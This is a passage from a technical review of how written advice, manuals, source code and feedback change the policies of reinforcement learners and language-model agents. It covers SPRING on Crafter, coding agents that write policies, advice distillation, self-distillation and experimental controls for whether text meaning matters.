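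The two numbers in a Beta prior act like counts of heads and tails already seen, so the model's choice of numbers determined how much evidence a phrase counted as. "Very certain" counted as 20 flips. If the coin were really fair, another 20 flips, half of them heads, would lower the estimate only from 0.9 to 0.7. An expert who used the phrase more loosely than this weight implied would mislead the learner for a long time, even if the model had interpreted the sentence correctly.

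After the language model has supplied a prior, an ordinary bandit can make the decisions. In *LLM-PriorCB*, a language model estimates rewards from descriptions of the options, the system condenses these estimates into priors, and a bandit updates the priors from real results. Using a language model for every decision may waste money. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do We Need LLMs?* that simple bandits working from text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) were at least as accurate as language-model systems, at a fraction of the cost.

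### Playing from a research paper

In *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), the language model reads a document and then plays the game itself, with no training in between. The team, which included several people who worked on Read and Reward, gave GPT-4 the source text of the paper that introduced Crafter, a game in which the player gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Crafter has 22 achievements, and some depend on long chains of earlier ones. For example, the player must make a wooden pickaxe before mining stone.

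The system first asks the language model whether each paragraph of the paper would help a player, and discards those that would not. It then extracts lists of objects, goals, actions and requirements from the remaining paragraphs and combines them into a set of notes.

During play, a separate program turns the screen into a short description of nearby objects, the player's health and the inventory. The language model then answers nine questions at every step, and the last answer is the action. The questions include what went wrong with the last action, which sub-tasks matter most and whether the requirements for each possible action are met. Each question comes with the notes, the last two descriptions and only the earlier answers it depends on.

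| Player | Crafter score | Average reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | not applicable |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 | 1 million |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy inside it, was the best of the reinforcement learners. SPRING had nearly twice its score but only 5% more reward, which is well within the variation between runs. The gap in score is larger because the scoring formula rewards variety. Two players can both average 11 achievements per game, but one that always gets the same 11 scores about 9%, while one that gets each of the 22 half the time scores 50%. SPRING was much better at reaching rare achievements, such as making stone pickaxes, which it did more than ten times as often as the reinforcement learners.

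Wu and colleagues also varied what the model read:

| Text supplied | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Notes from the full paper | 12.3 |
| The same notes with one requirement removed | 9.4 |
| Only the actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| No notes | 0.5 |

The score may have fallen from 12.3 to 0.5 simply because removing the notes also removed the list of permitted actions. A player that doesn't know the names of its moves will fail whatever else it knows, and this one did worse than random play. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 contributed no knowledge of its own. The researchers argued that GPT-4 couldn't have known Crafter because its training data ended in September 2021, but the game closely imitates Minecraft, and GPT-4 later did well on the quiz about the game's rules.

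The gap between 8.2 and 12.3 is therefore more informative. Both agents knew the actions and their requirements, and adding the rest of the paper raised the reward by about half.

Having the paper wasn't enough, either. Given the full notes and asked only for the best action, GPT-4 averaged 2.4. With all nine questions in a plain list, it averaged only 4.3, because it often didn't use its earlier answers when choosing an action. GPT-3.5 with the complete system averaged 3.3. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING did worse with GPT-4-turbo than with the original GPT-4, partly because the newer model was worse at spatial reasoning.

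Reading at every step was also expensive. SPRING could make 4,500 queries in one game, which cost up to $270 at 2023 prices. It didn't learn from play, so its performance didn't improve. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), a learner that queried a language model for hints every ten steps clearly outperformed SPRING after five million training steps.

### Current agents with a new game's guide

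Simple language tasks that were difficult for earlier learners are easy for pretrained language models. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) used a text version of the BabyAI grid worlds to test a method for learning skills, but dropped four of the five tasks because a plain language-model agent already solved them.

Long games remain difficult. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 current models play a new survival game for seven hours. Each model had the game's public guide and could write programs, but couldn't search the web. Twelve completed at least nine of the ten introductory courses, and ten worked out how to sow, harvest and cook. Only five finished a 37-piece shelter, and only two defeated a boss. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 48.7 out of 100, although it built no shelter.

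The agents sometimes failed to use what they had read. The guide explains on a single page how to build the shelter and how to fit a lock, which takes two pieces of wood and one stone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra saw the counter reach 37 out of 37 pieces, then moved on without fitting the lock. Most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected an action, but nothing in the game reminded them to fit the lock. A learner trained by reward might never try a lock because it had no reason to, but it wouldn't forget a step that had repeatedly earned it points.

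The stronger agents rarely chose moves one at a time. They wrote scripts for repetitive work and revised them when something went wrong. Gemini 4 Argon built and locked its shelter, using 1,935 actions in the whole game. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 13,117, mostly moving and gathering one step at a time, and placed one piece.

Each model played only once, so the ranking could easily change in another run. All 14 had the guide, so the experiment shows how well current agents use a document but not how much it helped them.

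### Writing the policy as a program

If an agent can write a script for part of a game, it may be able to write the whole policy. Kadkol and Wong's language model did this in RLang, but they used the result to warm-start a learner. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) removed the learner.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-6 Astra and read the environment's source code instead of a manual. It then wrote a policy as an ordinary program, tested it, examined the failures and revised it, using at most 1,600 test episodes. The finished program ran without a language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learners it competed with.

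It beat the standard model-free learners (those that don't learn a world model) in 15 of 16 online tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle between eight marines and nine, where it won 85% of games and the learner QMIX won 95%. The table compares the environment steps needed to reach a set level of performance in five of the tasks. The figures for the model-free learners are from whichever of two baselines needed fewer steps.

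| Task | Reinforcement learner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key and go through a locked door) | 400,000 (DreamerV3) | 1,789 |
| Memory (remember an object seen earlier) | not reached | 1,221 |
| StarCraft battle, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 972,874 (MBVD, in one run of three) | 70,711 |
| Lunar lander without wind | 1,100,000 (DreamerV3) | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker | 633,333 (PPO) | 529,773 |

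The ratio of over 200 understates how quickly the agent solved DoorKey. The count of 1,789 steps includes a final check of 100 episodes, which at about 18 steps each would account for nearly the whole count. The agent probably wrote a working program almost immediately and used the rest of its steps to confirm that it worked.

The walker is very different. Its program made the robot's body move ahead of the supporting foot until the robot fell over. After studying the falls, the agent made changes that included lowering a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, and the robot stayed upright. This is still trial and error, with a language model deciding what to change, and it saved only about 16% of the steps.

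Sparse rewards hurt the coding agent much less than they hurt the learners, QMIX and DQN. When Zhang and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards, the learners never succeeded on the StarCraft and DoorKey tasks. The coding agent's results barely changed on four of the five tasks, but its win rate on the fifth, the marine battle, fell to 56%. The agent depended less on intermediate rewards because it could see from the code where the reward was, while a learner needs rewards to discover what works.

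The agent did worse on tasks that require fine physical control. In one set of tests, it had to write policies using only recorded data and the source code. It easily beat the learners on mazes. On MuJoCo locomotion, which is simulated running and hopping, it averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learner. On Adroit, in which a robotic hand handles objects, it scored 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a learner that simply imitated the recordings. A physics engine's code specifies exactly how a leg will respond to a force, but finding the right sequence of forces is still hard.

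The programs were also fragile. The DoorKey program's success rate fell from 100% to zero when the usual seven-by-seven view was reduced to five-by-five. A single revision, made from the source code without any testing, restored it to 100%. Similar revisions for larger changes in StarCraft helped much less. A program written for eight marines against nine won no games after it was revised for 27 against 30.

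These step counts don't include the cost of running GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. If the simulator is cheap to run, training an ordinary learner might cost less. The saving in steps matters most when each trial is expensive or dangerous.

### What the source code adds

An expert's prose is never a complete description of a simulated environment, unlike the source code, which determines what every action does in every state, what the agent can see, when it receives a reward and when the episode ends. *SmartPlay* (2023) points out that the notes SPRING took from the Crafter paper don't say how much wood a crafting table needs or how many stones a furnace needs. SPRING also never placed a stone, an achievement that random play often reaches, because the Crafter paper didn't mention any benefit from doing it.

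Prose can contain information that code leaves out. A good manual describes which strategies work, whereas the code for chess would specify only which moves are legal. Unlike advice, code also sets the goal, because it includes the reward function.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their 16 online tasks without the source code. The agent still had a description of each task and the public documentation for its observations and actions, and it could still test its programs. Access to the code improved the average score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. Most of the differences were small. With or without the code, the agent succeeded every time on all four MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey.

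Even without the code, the agent outscored the model-free learners on the same 15 of 16 tasks, so reading the source can't be the main reason for that result. The agent had three other advantages, which the experiment doesn't separate: written documentation, the ability to test and revise its programs, and GPT-6 Astra's prior knowledge. That prior knowledge may be substantial, because these are well-known public benchmarks and its training data may have included their code or other people's solutions.

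Where the code did help, it often supplied facts that the agent would otherwise have had to observe. In a MiniGrid task with four connected rooms, the code showed that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so an agent that had seen the opening could infer that the rest of the wall was solid. The program written with the code needed 28.4 actions per episode on average, compared with 34.4 for programs written without it.

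The code made a much larger difference when the agent couldn't run tests. In the Kitchen tasks, a simulated robot has to complete four jobs, such as moving a kettle and turning on a burner. The agent could learn only from recordings. On the version with few complete demonstrations, programs written without the code finished all four jobs in 3% of episodes, compared with 92% for programs written with it.

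The recordings showed when the robot had earned a reward but not which object the reward was for. The code contained each object's target position, so the agent could work out which movements had completed which job. It could then ignore burner movements that didn't count when learning to handle the kettle. An agent without the code could learn such things by trial and error in the online tasks but not from recordings alone, so a description of how the environment worked was far more useful when the agent had only recordings.

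## Does the benefit last once the advice is withdrawn?

SPRING played Crafter well only while its notes were in the prompt. Goyal and colleagues, however, trained agents with language rewards, and those agents kept their advantage after the rewards ended.

To test whether an agent has absorbed its advice, we can remove the text and compare the agent with one that never had it. An agent may stop needing the text without having absorbed it. The Civilization II program needed its manual only early in the game, but it can't have absorbed the manual, because it discarded its weights after every turn.

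Distillation trains a policy that receives no advice to imitate one that does. The advised policy, π(a|s, text), acts while the system records each situation and action. The second policy, π(a|s), then trains on these records by minimising −ln π(a|s). If the advised policy picks up a key in a situation where the second policy would do so with probability 0.2, the loss for that action is 1.61, and it falls to 0.11 once the probability reaches 0.9.

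### Coaching an agent and then leaving it alone

Olivia Watkins and colleagues built a system around distillation in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*. They tested it in BabyAI's grid worlds and in mazes, where the agent was either a simple moving point or the four-legged Ant. Training had three stages:

1. **Learning simple advice.** On easy tasks, a scripted coach told the agent at every step which way to go or what to do. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the advice as well as for finishing the task.
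2. **Learning richer advice.** The coach could also name a waypoint several steps ahead, or a subgoal such as "Open the blue door". Reinforcement learning was slow to teach some of these forms. Instead, the agent completed tasks using simple advice while the system recorded the richer advice that applied at each moment. Supervised training then linked the richer advice to the same actions.
3. **Removing the advice.** The coach guided the agent through a new task, and a fresh policy learned to reproduce its actions without seeing the advice.

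The table gives success rates on new tasks. No agent had advice during these tests.

| New task | Trained with simple advice | Trained with richer advice | Trained on demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 6×6 maze | 90% | 99% | 87% | 27% |
| Point, 13×13 maze | 16% | 45% | 28% | 8% |
| Ant, 3×3 maze | 25% | 80% | not available | 0% |
| Ant, 7×10 maze | 0% | 0% | not available | 0% |
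| Unlocking a door in a grid world | 4% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Only the subgoals in the grid worlds were given in words. The richer advice in the maze rows, which produced the most impressive results, consisted of coordinates. With advice in words, the agent learned to find a matching key and unlock a door in only 10% of attempts, though that was still better than the alternatives.

### Units of advice and environment steps

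The savings reported earlier for this system are measured in units of advice. Watkins and colleagues counted one unit each time a supervisor gave a direction, a waypoint, a demonstrated action or a reward. They chose this measure because a person's time is often the main cost of training.

Ranking types of advice by environment steps can give the opposite order from ranking them by units of advice. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 episodes of 100 steps when it gets a direction at every step, and 1,500 such episodes when it gets a waypoint every ten steps. The directions take 100,000 steps and 100,000 units of advice. The waypoints take 150,000 steps but only 15,000 units. The experiments showed the same pattern. Simple advice, such as a direction at every step, is easy to interpret and needed no more steps than richer advice, but someone had to give many more units of it.

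The unit counts a reward the same as a piece of advice, even though a simulator can often calculate rewards without human effort. The researchers acknowledged this weakness. The twentyfold advantage over reinforcement learning therefore applies only if a person has to supply each reward. In a small test with real coaches and only two runs per condition, 30 minutes of coaching produced an Ant that performed about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning with some 3,000 more units.

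Distillation can also limit final performance. In the two smaller Ant mazes, reinforcement learning became nearly perfect after a million units, while the distilled policies levelled off below that. A distilled policy copies the advised agent's misreadings along with its successes, and the last stage has no reward to correct the misreadings.

### Help during training only

Language-model agents need temporary help for a further reason. Many train with GRPO, a method that makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, all eight fail 92% of the time. At a 50% chance, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. But if advice raises the chance to 99%, all eight succeed 92% of the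 time.

In *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model working on mathematics problems could decide when to consult up to three copies of an expert, a larger language model. Consulting was one of the model's actions, so it learned from the final reward when asking was worthwhile. At training step s, the system passed on each reply with probability 1/s, so help quickly became rare. If the model asked equally often at every step, it would receive about as many replies in the first 100 steps as in five steps of unrestricted access.

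The model then attempted three sets of competition problems without the expert's help. Its average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 59.2% after reinforcement learning without an expert and 42.5% before any training. The untrained model reached only 49.4% with the expert's help during the test. Training it to copy the expert's solutions gave 35.3% or 43.2%, depending on how many parameters the training changed.

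The expert's knowledge seems to matter more than being able to ask. When the experts were copies of the model's starting version, accuracy was 58.9%, no better than without them. Using a different model of similar size as the expert raised accuracy to 60.7%.

*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the help to the model's progress. It keeps short notes on general principles, procedures for each type of task and common mistakes. After each round of attempts, a second language model compares successes with failures and edits the notes accordingly. It adds notes while the success rate is low, revises them at intermediate rates and shortens them once the first model succeeds reliably.

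The researchers tested PATS with and without its notes, so we can see how much the trained model depended on them. They did the same for SkillRL, an earlier method that keeps a library of written skills for use at test time. These are success rates on the household chores in ALFWorld:

| Model size | Training method | Tested without text | Tested with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO, no text | 67.9% | not applicable |
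| | SkillRL | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| | PATS | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO, no text | 71.7% | not applicable |
| | SkillRL | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| | PATS | 89.3% | 90.0% |

The smaller SkillRL model depended heavily on its library and, without it, did much worse than a model that had never seen any text. The PATS models did about equally well either way. At the larger model size, however, SkillRL with its library still scored highest.

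Only part of PATS's advantage comes from the notes. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on demonstrations that taught it to use such notes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with this preparation but no notes afterwards scored 73.6%, compared with 80.7% for one that built up its notes from an empty set, so the notes added about 7 points. Poorly managed notes were worse than none. The score was 68.1% when the system could add and delete notes but not revise them, although results varied considerably between runs, and 70.2% when it started from a ready-made library of 55 entries. Shi and colleagues conclude that the text that helps most at test time isn't necessarily the best text for training. Training an agent on a complete manual may therefore be a mistake.

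In *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching the web. An agent gets help only when every unaided attempt at a task has failed. The system then adds a list of actions from a known solution to the prompt as a reference plan. It searches for the shortest opening part of the list that leads to a success, which takes extra attempts on each hard task.

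An agent that succeeds with a plan may learn only to follow plans. To prevent this, the training treats a guided attempt as evidence about the unguided policy. It multiplies the update for each token (a word or part of a word) by

π(token | task) / π(token | task, plan)

and limits how far the update can go. The update therefore changes what the model does when it sees only the task.

The table shows accuracy without guidance for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on four sets of search questions.

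| Question set | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Action guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15.5% | 25.2% | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| WebWalkerQA | 3.8% | 12.1% | 32.2% | 39.9% |
| XBench | 14.0% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 8.0% | 15.3% | 26.3% | 20.4% |

When Ji and colleagues removed the step that transfers guided behaviour to the unguided policy, accuracy on GAIA fell from 35.9% to 22.3%, below the result for reinforcement learning alone. Succeeding with guidance during training was not enough to improve the unguided agent.

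### Learning from comments on past attempts

Unlike a score, which shows only how well an attempt did, a comment can explain what went wrong. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments made during training improve a model's first attempt when no comments are available. The model answered a question, received a comment from a much larger model and tried again.

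Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts usually did little to improve the first. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, the model learned to use comments, but its accuracy on first attempts, made without them, was 35%, compared with 37% for training on scores alone. Distilling the improved second attempts into the policy for first attempts raised that accuracy to 80%. The gain was much smaller on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where distillation reached 55%, compared with 53% for training on scores alone.

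If comments make every second attempt succeed, comparing second attempts with one another gives the zero signal described above. The researchers instead compared each second attempt with the average first attempt. If a quarter of first attempts succeed, a successful second attempt scores 0.75 above that average, and the model keeps learning until its first attempts are as good as its second attempts.

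Training the model to predict the comments worked even better on Knights and Knaves, reaching 88% accuracy. Predicting advice helped only slightly when Watkins and colleagues tried it with their much smaller networks. A pretrained language model may gain more because it can already connect a criticism to the relevant part of an answer.

Song, Chen and colleagues also replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Distillation worked less well with these sentences, so the content of the comments helped. But the commenter had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so the comments could also have contained knowledge that the learner lacked.

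Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, had no larger model. In their method, SDPO, a model writes a program and receives feedback such as an error message, along with a successful solution if one of its other attempts produced one. It then recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt with this feedback in view. The training signal for a token is

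ln [π(token | problem, feedback) / π(token | problem)]

with the earlier tokens of the attempt included in both conditions. If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the signal is +1.10. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is −1.61. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same signal. On a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts.

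The test used the same problems as the training, with additional checks on each program. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. On the unseen problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. The models trained with SDPO had learned from the feedback, but mostly how to solve the training problems.

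The same thing happened with science questions. After training on chemistry, an SDPO model scored 77.7% on new chemistry questions, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. Its average accuracy in the other subjects tested fell by 16.6 points, while GRPO's rose by 1.6.

One possible reason is that a model shown the answer has no need to express doubt or try alternatives, so a model trained to match it may stop doing so even when it lacks the answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) links such losses to models expressing less uncertainty. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports similar damage to how models search for answers during long reasoning. Song, Chen and colleagues' method may be less vulnerable because it uses the real score to decide which second attempts to reinforce, whereas SDPO trains the model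 to match the advised version without checking whether each change improves the score.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and stores what it learns as text. A language model reads records of several attempts, including scores and comments, and rewrites the instructions in the prompt. The system keeps a revision if it improves the results on those examples, then tests it on a larger set.

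With an 8-billion-parameter model, GEPA averaged 54.9% over six tasks, using about 3,900 attempts per task. GRPO averaged 48.9% with 24,000 attempts, and the original prompt averaged 45.2%. GRPO did better on one task, the AIME mathematics competition, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of comments, because GEPA edits a prompt while GRPO changes the model's parameters.

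GEPA's entire benefit comes from the prompt, so removing the new instructions would return the model to its starting level. But text is easier to transfer to another model than parameters are. Instructions written for the 8-billion-parameter model also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a different company's model, from 53.0% to 62.0%.

### When to keep the text

Keeping advice available as text gives the system more tokens to process each time it runs. In ALFWorld, the smaller SkillRL model processed about 45,600 tokens on average with its library, while PATS without notes processed about 10,200. If the advice is the same in every case, as with "a key opens the door of its own colour", the system can absorb it and avoid this extra processing.

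Distillation can't work fully when the text contains facts that the agent has no other way of knowing. The policy that best imitates an advised one without seeing its text is an average over the texts that might have been present:

π(a|s) = Σ P(text|s) π(a|s, text)

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that such training pushes the model towards this average and that some loss always remains. For the loss defined earlier, the excess over the advised policy's own loss is the mutual information between the text and the advised action, given the situation.

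Suppose each patient's report names one of eight drugs, all equally often, based on a laboratory result that the policy can't see. An advised policy that follows the report always chooses the named drug. The distilled policy gives each drug a probability of one in eight, and its excess loss is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, however long it trains. If the policy could see the laboratory result, it could learn to choose the right drug without the report. Watkins and colleagues' agents could similarly do without the coach, because they could see the layout of the maze and work out the coach's advice from it.

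Facts can also change after training. If a new trial shows that drug five is unsafe, a hospital can correct a written guideline the same day, and a policy that reads the guideline can respond immediately. A policy that learned the old guideline during training will keep recommending drug five until someone retrains it. In such settings, the policy should learn how to read the report, and the report has to stay in its input.

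## Is it the meaning of the text that changes the policy?

A hospital that includes a guideline in a policy's input expects the policy's choices to change when the guideline changes. A higher score with the guideline than without it doesn't prove that the choices will change, because text can improve a policy in ways unrelated to the text's meaning.

One is added capacity, which probably produced much of the benefit that remained when researchers scrambled the Civilization II manual.

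Text can also act as a label. If every training task comes with its own document, a learner can memorise what worked with each document, just as it could if the tasks were numbered. *Learning to Query Internet Text for Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nottingham, Pyla and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in NetHack, a dungeon game. The learner had to choose which of two monsters to eat to gain a particular resistance, such as to fire, and received a wiki page about each monster. One version got each page as a vector from a pretrained language model, and another got only the answers to a few fixed questions about the page. The version with the vectors did better on the training monsters, because the vectors helped it tell individual monsters apart, but it had no advantage on new ones.

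A document may only prompt a pretrained model to use knowledge it already had, especially on well-known benchmarks like those where GPT-6 Astra wrote good policies whether or not it had the source code.

### Controls and what they rule out

Each control replaces the real text and keeps the rest of the system the same. Suppose the real text is "fetch the key before you go to the door".

| Control | Example | What it rules out if the real text works better |
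|---|---|---|
| No text | (nothing) | The learner would have done as well unaided |
| Scrambled text | "door the before key go you the to fetch" | The benefit comes only from added capacity, length or individual words |
| Text from another task | Advice on crossing a river | Any fluent text in the same format would help as much |
| Key fact reversed | "Go to the door before you fetch the key" | The topic and vocabulary are enough |
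| Invented names or rules | "A morvel opens a trisk", in a game made for the test | The benefit comes from knowledge acquired in pretraining |

Unlike the others, the last control changes the game along with the text, so an agent without the text should do no better than chance. If it does better, the invented rules are probably too easy to guess.

If scrambled text works as well as real text, the agent may still be using individual words, as the Civilization II program could use "irrigate".

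Text from another task can also serve as a label for the current one. If a learner always trains on task A with the manual for task B, it can still use that manual to recognise task A. Giving it a randomly chosen manual in each episode removes the label, so comparing the two arrangements shows how much the label helps.

Unrelated text may also do harm. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared data science guidance with instructions for setting up office supplies, matched in length to within 1%. It used the office text as a control but did not assume it was harmless, because irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does.

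Reversing a fact in the text is the most direct test, but the expected result depends on whether the environment changes too. If only the text changes, an agent that follows it should do worse. If the environment changes to match, an agent that follows the text should do about as well as before, and one that relies on memory should do worse.

### Measuring the change in a policy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to penalise a policy for leaving its prior, can also measure how far a text moves a policy:

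D = Σ π(a|s, text) ln[π(a|s, text) / π(a|s)]

Suppose that in one state the agent can fetch the key, go to the door or wander about.

| | Fetch the key | Go to the door | Wander | Divergence from the no-text policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Real text | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 nats |
| Scrambled text | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 nats |

For the real text, the sum is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.376 − 0.110 − 0.069, which is about 0.20 nats. This is about ten times the 0.02 nats for the scrambled text. The effect of word order has to be calculated directly, as the divergence of the real-text policy from the scrambled-text policy, which is about 0.10 nats. Subtracting 0.02 from 0.20 doesn't give this value because divergences aren't additive.

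Measuring a small divergence takes many samples. If researchers estimated each policy from 100 sampled actions, even two identical policies would appear to differ by about 0.02 nats on average. In that case, the measured effect of the scrambled text could be entirely noise. Averaging over states can also hide a real effect. If the text matters in only one state out of a hundred, a divergence of 0.20 in that state becomes an average of 0.002.

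Divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. If the door is locked and only fetching the key earns a reward of 1, the real text raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8. If the door is already open and only going to the door earns the reward, the same text lowers the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.1. The divergence is 0.20 nats in both cases, so experimenters have to measure return as well.

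Return alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent followed the text, either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an agent attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. It succeeded 23% of the time without written guidance, 40% with useful guidance and 20% with harmful guidance on the same subjects. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. The agent may have ignored the harmful guidance, or it may have followed it where doing so made little difference. Measuring how its actions changed would help distinguish these two cases.

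### Playing text games with meaningless codes

In text adventures such as Zork I, the player sees only written descriptions and acts by giving written commands. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested on 12 games whether playing them requires reading. The standard agent used a neural network to read each description and each permitted command, then estimated the command's action value. A second agent received a fixed random code in place of each text, so even two descriptions that differed by a single word got unrelated codes.

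The agent with the codes did about as well as the agent that read the text. It averaged 25% of the available points at the end of training, compared with 21% for the reading agent, and scored lower on only one game, Zork I. But most of its lead came from a single game, Pentari, where it scored 51.9 and the reading agent 26.5. An agent that saw the commands in full but only the name of its current location averaged 12%. The details of the descriptions therefore mattered, but mainly because they helped the agent tell situations apart.

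Yao and colleagues blamed the usual setup of these experiments. The agents trained and played on the same game, which was mostly predictable, and chose from a short list of valid commands, so they could succeed by memorising which command had worked in which situation.

In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu and colleagues (2022) replied that codes and language solve different problems. Codes help an agent remember where it is and what it has seen elsewhere, such as the location of a lantern. Adding a code for this information to an agent that read the text raised its average score on six games from 28% to 36%. When the researchers then removed the part that read the text, the score fell to 21%. Even with a perfect code for the true state of the game, an agent that couldn't read scored 22%.

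When a single code stands for the whole situation, the code for a room with the window ajar has nothing in common with the code for the same room with the window open, so the agent has to learn about each separately. Yao and colleagues had used separate codes for the description, the inventory and the location, so two situations with the same inventory still shared part of their code. That earlier agent averaged 34% on these six games, close to the best result here. The reply therefore shows that an agent needs some way to carry over what it learns to similar situations, but it is weaker evidence that the agent needs the meaning of the words to do this.

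Changing the words is a clearer test. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on household games, such as putting objects back where they belong, and then tested them on games with unfamiliar vocabulary.

| How the agent represents text | Score with familiar words | Score with new words |
|---|---|---|
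| Random codes | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Albert, a pretrained language model | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, a pretrained language model | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With familiar words, the codes matched the word vectors and performed almost as well as the language models, but they were nearly useless with new words because the code for an unseen word is random. The coded agent also scored nothing in Zork I when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or swapped in synonyms, while an agent with an unmodified RoBERTa did about as well as it had with the original text.

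Pretraining didn't guarantee that the agent would keep using the meaning of the text. When Gruppi and colleagues used the game's rewards to adjust the language model, the agent learned less well and did worse when the text was reworded. In Zork I, the model's vector for "bloody axe" moved towards its vector for "kitchen" because the two appeared together in a situation that earned a reward.

### Does the content matter to a pretrained model?

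In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the full set of controls on language models. The texts were skills, which are short written procedures for a type of task. The tasks were 300 logic problems with invented vocabulary, so the models couldn't recall the answers. The table shows how each text changed accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the 12 models.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | Qwen-14B | GPT-5-mini |
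|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a skill | 29% | 39% | 57% | 100% |
| Correct skill | +52 | +49 | +17 | −1 |
| Same skill, paraphrased | +56 | +47 | +14 | −1 |
| Same skill, wrong name | +50 | +43 | +16 | −1 |
| Right name, different content | −1 | +7 | +1 | 0 |
| Skill for another subject | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Skill with a misleading rule | +50 | +46 | +15 | −19 |

For the three models that the skill helped, the benefit remained when the skill's wording or name changed, but almost disappeared when its content changed. This is good evidence that the models used the meaning of the procedure, although they were answering questions rather than acting in an environment.

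The misleading version allowed the model to apply a rule backwards, which could lead to a wrong answer. Most models did about as well with it as with the correct skill, so they presumably used the sound parts and ignored the faulty permission. GPT-5-mini had nothing to gain from any skill, but it lost 19 points with the misleading one. In an experiment that tested only the correct version, such a model would appear unaffected by the text.

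On 283 competition mathematics problems, none of the texts changed any model's accuracy by more than five points. *SkillCenter* (2026) may help explain this. It found that skills picked from a large library by keyword search never beat irrelevant texts of the same length. Supplying exactly the right skill made a decisive difference only when the model lacked the knowledge in that skill.

Results are less encouraging for agents that learn from written notes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that consult either full records of earlier successes or short lessons drawn from earlier attempts. Emptying the records or replacing them with irrelevant ones caused large drops in performance on most tasks. On simulated websites, removing the lessons lowered the success rate, but replacing them with irrelevant statements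 or strings of symbols usually did little harm. The agents seemed to benefit from having a block labelled as experience in the prompt, whatever it contained.

In the same study, corrupting the lessons also had little effect. This result is less informative, because in the published example the corruption replaced a few words with error markers and left most of the advice readable. Zhao and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents neglect lessons: many are too vague to guide an action, the model gives more weight to the current situation, and on some tasks its existing knowledge is enough. A lesson such as "refine the search query" would probably add little to what a modern language model already does.

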